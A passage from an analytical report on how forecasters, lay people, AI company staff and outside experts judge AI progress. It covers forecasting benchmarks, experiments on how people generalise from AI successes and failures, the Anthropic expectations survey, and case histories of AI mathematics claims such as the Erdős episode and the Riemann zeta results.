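Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already criticised how the institute presented such comparisons. In February, the institute's summary of a LEAP survey called superforecasters the "most bullish" group about automated forecasting. Their median forecast was that AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the summary left out most of the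 reservations in the full report. Many superforecasters expected an early AI win partly because of the test's design. They said that the human forecasts were old, that many questions depended more on access to data than on judgement, and that so many systems were tested so often that one might eventually win by luck.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its objection was reasonable, since predicting that AI will pass a test is different from believing that passing it matters. As evidence that people were still ahead, it noted that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on market questions, but that lead had disappeared by July.

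Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. In its four quarterly comparisons from summer 2024 to spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems every time, by about 20 points in the last one. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd among all 1,130 participants, but only 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Both results predate ForecastBench's July results, so they don't reliably show whether people are still ahead.

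AI forecasters could produce many good general forecasts cheaply, but matching superforecasters isn't enough to show that they can judge AI results well. Superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress in 2022, and a system that relies on past frequencies could make the same mistake. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and conditions are changing. The recent results weaken that as a general claim, but sparse data remain a problem for training. Wen and colleagues could train on 6,000 pairs of ideas with known winners, but no comparable set exists of thousands of independent AI breakthroughs whose consequences are already clear.

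It would also be hard to check such a system's reasoning. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to explain its choice before giving it, accuracy was only about 48%, so the successful version named a winner without explaining why. A laboratory could still use it to decide which experiments to run first, because the experiments would soon reveal any mistakes, but an official deciding how to respond to a new AI result may not find out for years whether a prediction was right. Good Judgment also points out that ForecastBench doesn't test the ability to choose questions. Someone has to notice a result and turn its possible consequences into a question before a person or a machine can forecast them.

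## Experiments on what lay people infer from watching AI succeed or fail

Most people judge AI by the answers it gives them and by what they hear about it. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which lay people watch an AI system succeed or fail at one task and then predict how well it will do at another.

### Generalising from one answer to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" to describe how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered another. For example, someone who sees a model solve a university physics problem may expect it to manage school mathematics but infer nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

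Vafa and colleagues asked people online to estimate the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to another question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including the 57 subjects of MMLU, the exam benchmark in Steinhardt's contest.

In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates. The team therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would, and showed participants the predicted pairs more often. They collected 18,972 judgements. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which had about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the model's first answer was right and 50% for guessing. People therefore generalise in a fairly consistent way that depends on the content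 of the questions. They also react more to mistakes. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that someone would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

Seeing a model answer a hard question correctly can wrongly raise people's trust in it on an easy one. For example, Llama-2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, correctly answered an economics question about someone who saves $10 of every extra $100 they earn. Answering it requires knowing that economists care about how people divide the extra $100, not their whole income. People who saw this success became more confident that the model could do a short calculation with small whole numbers (the answer is −3), but it got the calculation wrong.

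The same inference about a person would be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that a student can do the calculation. They also think the student has a 60% chance of answering the economics question correctly if they can do the calculation, and a 20% chance if they can't. A correct answer then triples the odds that the student can do the calculation from 7:3 to 21:3, which raises the estimate to 87.5%. But a language model may answer the economics question by drawing on many similar exam questions in its training data. If it is about as likely to answer correctly whether or not it can do the calculation, the estimate should stay close to 70%.

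Errors like this can make a more capable model do worse on the questions people choose to give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do only arithmetic, and a better one that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. A user who tests the weaker model asks it only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. A user who tests the better model concludes that it can do all mathematics, asks it all 300 questions, and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, the second user is worse off despite having the better model.

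The effect was much smaller in the data. The team scored eight models on how well their performance matched people's expectations, as predicted by BERT. GPT-4 came first, with 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, when right and wrong answers counted equally. It came last when the team assumed that a user would rely on a model only if at least 99% sure its answer was right, but the eight scores then ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. These scores depend almost entirely on the questions each model got wrong, and they imply that people would have given every model a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right. This is good evidence that people don't foresee models' mistakes, but it gives very little support to the idea that better models make the problem worse.

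### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

People may fail to foresee these mistakes because they assume, contrary to Moravec's paradox, that AI struggles with the same things they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call this assumption human projection in *Human Learning about AI*. They tested it with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average adult, and failed about as often on easy problems as on hard ones.

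They then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance on some of these problems, and 222 others to predict the performance of a randomly chosen person.

| Chance of a correct answer | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted for a person | About 85% | About 30% |
| Predicted for ChatGPT | About 90% | About 65% |
| ChatGPT's actual rate | About 80% | About 80% |

Participants knew that ChatGPT was good at mathematics, but they expected it to do much worse on problems that people find hard. As a result, they overestimated its performance on the easiest problems and underestimated it on the hardest.

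How hard a problem is for humans also affected how participants responded to new evidence. They estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw its result on another problem and revised their estimate. Dreyfuss and Raux's figures imply that a success on a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. ChatGPT's performance was unrelated to how hard the problems were for humans, so participants should have given the easy and hard results equal weight.

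Experience did not reliably correct the assumption. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI system, and saw whether their choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use people for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones. When the AI appeared as a humanlike character named Morgan, 55% of participants ended up choosing the best policy and 34% ended up choosing the AI for everything. When it appeared as a "black box", those shares were 73% and 15%.

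These percentages come from only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, too, fewer people chose the black box for everything, but they were no more likely to choose the best policy, apparently because many misjudged which problems people found hard. The mistake may also have been hard to notice because it lost few correct answers. On ten problems of each type, using AI for everything would produce about 13.2 correct answers, compared with 14.4 for the best policy.

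An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), similarly found that people expected an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. This assumption is a bigger problem for judging AI than optimism or pessimism, because it leads the same person to expect too much on some tasks and too little on others.

### How people react to silly mistakes

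Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how people react when AI makes a mistake that a person would be unlikely to make. They used real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions by choosing from answers that people have already checked. Its mistakes come from misunderstanding the question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install the seat or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but the second is much stranger.

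The experiment had 905 participants, all parents or people expecting or trying to have a child. Each saw the chatbot, Dewey, give three helpful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were understandable misunderstandings for one group and strange ones for the other. Other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the strange mistakes, and their trust fell 75% more. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of those who saw the strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. In the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who saw the strange mistakes used it, compared with 3.3% of the other group.

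About 95% of Dewey's answers were helpful, according to the podcast Colloquy. Dewey judges similarity differently from a person when it matches questions to answers, so a strange mistake doesn't mean its other answers are worse. By contrast, if a person recommended baby food to someone asking about car seats, it would be reasonable to doubt their other advice.

Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that human projection is irrational. Someone who knows little about an AI system has to start from some assumption, and treating the system like a person may lead to a useful view faster than learning about every task separately. But their theoretical model predicts that as AI improves, people who project human difficulty will adopt it too late and then use it for everything, including tasks that people still do better. A public that behaved this way would be slow to notice progress and would then exaggerate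 it.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Someone with no false assumptions about which tasks are hard for AI still has to judge whether its answers are correct. A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's confidence in the answers. The experiments involved 301 people and used multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

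The researchers measured how often a correct answer received a higher probability than an incorrect one, which would be 50% with guessing. The rate was 59% to 60% for people who read the models' ordinary explanations and 75% to 78% for the models' own probabilities. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but little of it reached the users.

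People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers varied the explanations from a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" to a paragraph, which for GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words. People scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the bare statements, a difference that could easily be chance.

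Participants also overestimated how often the models answered the multiple-choice questions correctly. This may not mean that people overestimate AI in everyday use, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so only about half the answers were right. Someone used to asking a chatbot easier questions could have had a realistic view of its usual accuracy and still overestimated its accuracy in this experiment.

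The gap shrank when the explanations expressed the right amount of doubt. The researchers generated versions of each explanation that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, then analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's own probability. In these cases, people's confidence was more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So their original difficulty was partly due to missing evidence rather than poor judgement, which is the cause given in the bottleneck claim. Knowing when to doubt the model did not help people answer the questions themselves, because most lacked the knowledge to find the right answer.

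People who said they knew a topic well were no better at judging the models' answers on it. For GPT-3.5, they scored 60% and everyone else scored 58%, which is not evidence of a real difference. The topics were subjects such as physics, so the result doesn't show whether knowledge of AI helps.

### What people conclude from a published score

No published experiment appears to have measured what officials or members of the public conclude about AI progress from a benchmark result or a headline. The closest is *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), in which 162 participants each used one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Beforehand, they saw a page that scored a model on reasoning, speed and creativity. The reasoning and creativity scores came from rankings on LMArena, a site where users vote for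 the better of two models' answers. A third of participants saw an accurate page, a third saw one for a better model than they would use, and a third saw one for a worse model.

Before using the model, people who had seen the page for a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had seen the page for a worse one. After everyone had used their model to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent humorous acronyms, the difference in ratings was smaller but still present. The page influenced frequent chatbot users as much as anyone else. The quality of what participants produced depended on the model they had actually used, not on the page they had seen. Whether the model had met their expectations predicted how their opinions changed, but the quality of what they produced did not.

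The page also gave the model's name and release year, and someone who reads "GPT-5" already has an idea of what to expect, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the scores. The experiment also measured opinions of a single model, and someone can overrate today's model while underestimating how fast AI is improving.

People's existing beliefs may also change how they see the evidence. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked people to assess the reasoning in two texts on the same topic, one by AI and one by a person. Their ratings of the AI text depended significantly on what they already thought of AI's ability to reason. If sceptics see worse reasoning in a text because of their scepticism, and then treat it as new evidence against AI, they count their earlier belief twice. Showing sceptics and enthusiasts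 more AI writing might then do little to bring their views together.

The experiments on human projection suggest how the public might misread news about AI progress. People who hear that AI won an olympiad gold medal may expect it to be reliable at simple chores, while those who see a chatbot miscount the letters in "strawberry" may dismiss its mathematical ability. This is an inference, because participants predicted how an existing system would do on other questions, not what future systems would do. The experiments also didn't compare lay people with AI experts, so they can't show that experts would judge better. AI researchers seem to have made a similar mistake in a 2016 survey, when they expected robots to fold laundry decades before AI could prove top-level theorems.

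Most of the models in these experiments are also old. The finding that a model's description has a lasting influence comes from experiments with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. Steyvers and colleagues found similar results with three models, all from 2024 or earlier. The mathematics predictions were about a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and the most capable model in the study of human generalization was GPT-4. Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with the leading models of 2026.

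People may still generalise as they did then, but how far this misleads them depends on the model. On METR's time-horizon tasks, how hard a task is for humans predicts model success better than it did for ChatGPT on school mathematics, though still only roughly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if people can't tell where it is reliable. A new version of these experiments would need tasks that look easy but that current models still fail, and short calculations would probably no longer work.

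## AI company staff, outside experts and the public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked American adults and its own staff many of the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that both groups expected rapid progress, but the staff expected much more. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do and disagreed mostly about how it would develop.

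| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the usual time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of the job they do now | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% of workers' time | 75% |

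### How Anthropic ran the surveys

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults, and Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from every department. The adults came from an opt-in online panel, and Morning Consult weighted their answers to match the population. According to a detailed Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adults could answer "don't know", while staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option, which affects every comparison. Between 12% and 21% of adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left these answers out. If the Nobel question drew a typical share of them, only 31% to 34% of all the adults who saw it said that AI would be able to make such a discovery by 2030.

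Anthropic benefits commercially if people believe that AI will transform the economy. It does not present the staff's answers as a company forecast. Two of the five authors, Charles Jones and Anton Korinek, are university economists, though Korinek also advises the company. Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September. The answer about a Nobel-level discovery changed most, rising from 39% to 44%.

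### What the Nobel question measured

The Nobel question was about what AI would be able to do by 2030, whether or not anyone used it that way. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) therefore reads too much into the result when it says that 91% of employees expect AI to make Nobel-level discoveries by then. The figures are also shares of people, not probabilities. If nearly every employee put the chance at 60% and most adults put it at 45%, the survey could show a gap this wide even though the typical employee and the typical adult were only 15 percentage points apart.

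The standard was also unclear. Respondents estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level discovery, but very few skilled professionals ever make such a discovery. Respondents also had to decide how much human help to allow. One might think AI had already met the standard, because the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to two of the people behind AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Another might be waiting for an AI that chooses its own problem and solves it alone. The Riemann proof, which came three months after the survey, doesn't clearly settle the question either, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

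### Time saved, jobs and unemployment

The two groups disagree about some of what AI does now, including how much time it saves. Anthropic's staff were more than twice as likely as members of the public who use AI at work to say that it cut the time for a task by three-quarters or more. They may be right about their own work, since many of them write software and have the newest tools. But people often misjudge these savings. For example, METR found that experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

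Any such mistake would greatly affect the survey's most dramatic numbers. Sacher and colleagues entered each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model to calculate the growth they implied. The median adult's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%, fast enough to double the economy in about four and a half years. The 17.1% figure came from the model, though DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026) presented it as the staff's own estimate. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, beliefs about time saved contributed most to the gap between the two growth rates. If staff overestimate how much time AI saves, their implied growth rate is too high even if they are right about Nobel-level discoveries.

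People's answers about their own jobs may differ only because their jobs differ. A programmer who expects AI to do 75% of a programmer's work and a nurse who expects it to do 28% of a nurse's work could both be correct. Anthropic would have to ask both about the same job to find out whether they disagree about AI.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was almost equally strong in each. Sacher and colleagues think the groups share roughly the same theory of the labour market and differ in their experience of AI. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if some people simply tended to choose high numbers. Even a shared theory could be wrong, for example if both groups give too little thought to the new jobs AI might create and so expect too much unemployment.

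### Where outside experts stand

Experts outside the leading companies generally expect faster progress than the public and slower progress than company leaders. The best evidence comes from the first three LEAP surveys, in 2025. LEAP compared forecasts from its panel of 339 experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), with those of about 1,400 members of the public. The public's median implied less progress than the experts' on 71% of the comparable forecasts and more on 21%, with no clear difference on the rest. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public expected 10%.

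Experts have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and the public has underestimated it more. 23% of experts expected AI to saturate the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2030, compared with 6% of the public. Claude Fable 5 has already come close. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve an extremely hard mathematical problem by 2030. The Riemann proof met that description four years early, which gives the forecast a squared error of 0.64. Both questions are about mathematics, where AI has advanced especially quickly, so we can't conclude from them that experts are too cautious about AI in general.

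Company leaders had forecast that human-level AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029, and some also expected severe job losses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, though he was describing a possibility rather than giving a central estimate. LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030. These forecasts can't be scored yet.

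In LEAP, computer scientists, economists, industry specialists and policy researchers gave similar forecasts as groups, although individuals within each group disagreed widely. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance alone. These results give at most weak support to the popular belief that economists are sceptical about AI and people in the AI industry are enthusiastic.

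Anthropic's staff could still be unusual, because LEAP's results are weak evidence about whether insiders think differently. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry specialists worked for one of five leading companies, and one of those was Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. LEAP therefore compared academics mostly with people in industry who do not build the most capable models.

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024, and also surveyed AI experts, for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. KIRO 7 reports that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. About twice that share of the public expected a negative effect. Both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that the government would regulate it too loosely. Pew's results can't show that the public underestimates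 AI, because someone who expects it to do harm may also expect it to advance very quickly.

### Insider forecasts that have come due

These gaps don't show who is right, and most of the forecasts are about 2030 or later. A few insiders have made predictions that can already be checked. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year.

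That was too early, even for Amodei's own company. In August 2025, near the end of the six months, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their tasks to Claude. This measure is stricter than Amodei's, because an engineer who checks every line Claude writes hasn't fully delegated the task. But Zhou puts Claude's share of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems at over 80% in autumn 2026, a year after the deadline. People who dismissed Amodei's forecast as absurd were therefore more wrong than he was.

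Elon Musk, who ran xAI, was also too early. In December 2024 he thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. The forecast is too vague to score properly, but at the end of 2025 the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, made a more precise prediction in AI Digest's survey about 2025. AI Futures Project reports that his worst result relative to other forecasters was on the machine learning benchmark RE-Bench, where AI progressed more slowly than he had predicted.

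METR's staff erred in the other direction. They evaluate AI models rather than build them, but they see more of the evidence than most outsiders. A commenter on the prediction-market page *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* quoted an informal 2025 poll about the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026. On average, 12 people gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours, and 10 gave a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, exceeds both.

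Their squared errors are therefore 0.10 and 0.50, an average of 0.30, which is slightly worse than answering 50% to both questions. This is weak evidence of poor judgement, because a single measurement decides both questions, making them little more than one observation, and METR's estimates are very uncertain for tasks this long. Still, people whose job was to measure time horizons thought it unlikely that AI would get this far in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar mistake in January.

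Amodei may have been too early partly because the share of code that AI writes depends on people changing how they work, as well as on what models can do. But forecasts that depend on people adopting AI aren't always too optimistic. Forecasters in AI Digest's survey badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, though they slightly overestimated some benchmark scores. The insider forecasts that people remember are a poor sample, because journalists repeat a chief executive's boldest predictions and most of what staff expect never becomes public.

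Anthropic's most ambitious forecast is nearly due. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that most employees didn't necessarily agree. The Riemann proof is a strong sign that AI has reached this level in mathematics, but the forecast also covered biology, engineering and other fields. METR's estimate that Anthropic's research was progressing about twice as fast as in the past suggests that the company did not yet have such a system in October, since thousands of Nobel-level researchers would presumably have sped up the work more.

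Ordinary businesses' forecasts of their own AI use have a clearer record. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares the AI use that American firms told the Census Bureau they expected between 2023 and 2026 with their actual use. At first they adopted AI more slowly than they expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate. The firms may have learned from repeated feedback, which is one of Armstrong and Sotala's conditions for good expert judgement, or adoption may have become steadier and easier to predict.

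### Why insiders expect more

Anthropic's staff may expect more because they have seen better evidence. Much of what METR saw for its October assessment remains private, because Anthropic was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". But METR reports that even with this access, both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine the evidence.

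The August surveys also give some reason to doubt that unreleased models explain most of the gap. If staff had seen far more capable systems than the public had, they would probably have given very different answers about what AI could already do. Staff may have answered only about products on sale, but even then, seeing each new model a few months early helps only a little in forecasting four years ahead.

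Anthropic's preferred explanation is daily use, and its *Economics* page lists a companion note to the survey titled *Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future*. The company's staff do use AI far more than most people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken non-technical employees half the working week. According to Zhou, non-technical employees were also using AI for coding about 90 times a month in May 2026, up from twice a month the previous August.

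People who use AI heavily but do not work for an AI company can also have high expectations of it. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on how much of their work AI could already do. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* overstates the result in its headline, because that half includes everyone who chose 30% or more. Even so, these users think AI can already do at least as much of their work as the average American worker expects it to be able to do in 2030.

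This does not show that using AI raises people's expectations, because people who find Claude helpful are the ones who keep using it. Heavy use may also make people more confident without making them more accurate, and it did little to correct the developers' views in METR's trial.

Self-selection could create the same gap without anyone learning anything at work, since people who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to join a company that builds it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) cites investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that half of Anthropic's employees have been there for less than about nine months. If so, many staff had little time to change their minds before they answered the survey, and probably arrived with high expectations. But this is an outsider's estimate, and many new employees may have used similar tools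 in their previous jobs.

Staff who own shares also benefit if investors and customers believe that AI will advance quickly. This interest could influence what they say in public and, less consciously, what they believe, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The staff were answering an internal poll, and many said that AI would soon be able to do most of their own jobs. Staff at METR, a non-profit that doesn't sell AI models, also expect rapid progress. In an informal poll, more than half expected AI to be able to automate 95% of 2023's fully remote jobs before the end of 2030. LEAP's median expert expected AGI, defined differently, in 2050.

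METR's agreement with Anthropic's staff is less reassuring if both groups get their opinions from the same people. Many AI researchers in the San Francisco area read the same essays, attend the same events and move between the same organisations. Inside a company, employees also often hear their leaders' forecasts. If they adopt one another's views, 1,334 answers contain much less information than 1,334 independent judgements would. An anonymous survey can't correct for this, because people may sincerely share the views of those around them.

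### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A company could ask everyone it offers a job for forecasts, then ask them again a year later, including those who turned the job down. If new recruits already expect as much as long-serving staff do, self-selection explains most of the gap. If their expectations rise only after they start work, something about the job is responsible, perhaps access to private evidence, daily use of AI, colleagues' opinions or shares in the company.

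An experiment could isolate the effect of daily use. Researchers would give a random half of a group of outside workers a year's access to the best public agents, with training and enough computing power to use them heavily. Both halves would forecast the same events before and after that year. None of the workers would own shares in an AI company or have access to unreleased models, so a large rise in the expectations of those given the agents would show that use alone can produce much of the gap.

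Greater openness would help to test the effect of private information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides up its computing power. The company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. If LEAP's experts moved most of the way towards the staff's forecasts after seeing such figures, private evidence would be the most likely explanation for the gap. If they barely moved, the gap would more probably come from how people interpret the evidence or whom they listen to.

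Putting Anthropic's questions to staff at other AI companies, including Chinese ones, would help identify the effect of shared opinion, because those staff use similar tools but have different leaders and colleagues. Within each company, researchers could also compare employees who own many shares with those who own few, and pay both groups for accurate forecasts of events in the next year.

Researchers could fully explain why insiders expect more without knowing whether they are right. An employee who joined a company out of enthusiasm could be right, and one with excellent private evidence could misread it. To find out whether insiders judge AI results better, researchers would have to score staff, heavy users and outside experts on the same questions, and record every forecast before anyone inside the companies knows the results. Otherwise an employee could score well by having already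 seen the answer.

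## Case histories: AI in mathematics and the DeepSeek market fall

A case history follows a single result from its announcement to its outcome. It can show exactly where someone's judgement went wrong, which survey answers and tournament scores rarely do. But case histories can't be used to estimate how often people make the same mistake, because writers choose striking cases and soon forget announcements that everyone judged correctly. Some of the best recent cases come from mathematics, because its claims are precise and specialists can check them.

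### The Erdős claim of October 2025

Paul Erdős posed many problems that are still unsolved, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. OpenAI's GPT-5 dealt with ten problems that the mathematician Mark Sellke described in October 2025 as "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

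Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (quoted in Fortune, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, 2025). GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. Bloom had not known about those papers, and "open" on the website means only that Bloom is unaware of a solution (Ha, *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math*, 2025). Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing.

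The exaggeration came from changing a few words, which turned Sellke's description of a list into Weil's claim about the state of mathematics. To catch the error, Bloom needed to know how the list was made, but he didn't need to check a proof. Even a brilliant number theorist who had never used the website could easily have believed Weil.

GPT-5 had actually found papers that the keeper of the list had missed. This was evidence that it could search the literature well, but little evidence about whether it could prove anything new. A model that searches well would find those papers whether or not it could solve an open problem, so the likelihood ratio for the ability to solve open problems is close to 1.

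Some people then made the opposite mistake. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". When a company withdraws an exaggerated claim, readers should go back to what they believed before they heard it. They may also trust the company's next announcement less, but the company's unreliability isn't evidence of what AI can't do. Seven months later, an OpenAI model resolved a famous question that really was open, Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

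### The August result on the Riemann zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for many inputs *s* is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …. Mathematicians extend the function to other inputs, including complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The inputs where the function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that every zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lies on the critical line, where the real part of *s* is ½.

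Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic says that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Its first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again, and over a day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which tested ideas against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Sumner contributed little beyond encouragement. The copies also downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already found the result, a check that Weil's announcement lacked.

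The paper by Claude (2026) combines several earlier lines of research. It uses a quadratic form, a formula that assigns a positive or negative size to each direction in a space. Zeros on the line give positive directions, while zeros off it give negative ones. Information about the primes fixes the form's average size and average squared size, which sets a minimum number of positive directions. Similarly, if the numbers in a list add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five of them must be positive.

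A method of this kind proves that a share of the zeros lie on the line, but even a share of 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because it could still leave exceptions. Square numbers, for example, make up 0.1% of the first million whole numbers and 0.0001% of the first trillion. In the long run, non-squares make up 100% of whole numbers, yet there are infinitely many squares. Zeros off the line could be just as rare, and a single one would make the hypothesis false.

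James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who won the Fields Medal for work on prime numbers, called Claude's result "a genuinely interesting mathematical contribution" but saw "no pathway for any of these approaches" to the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, which quotes him, said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Anthropic didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof either.

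### Whether the November proof used the August method

Just over three months later, Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran the whole proof through two independent checking programs and reports that both finished the next day without errors (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

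The proof seems to owe little to the August method. Alpöge says it descends from an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found an elementary proof of a related statement about certain curves. Stepanov built a function with a repeated zero at each point he wanted to count. Such a function can have only a limited number of zeros, which limits the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, so Alpöge and Claude created a substitute by chaining theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested chaining about √*X* theta lifts.

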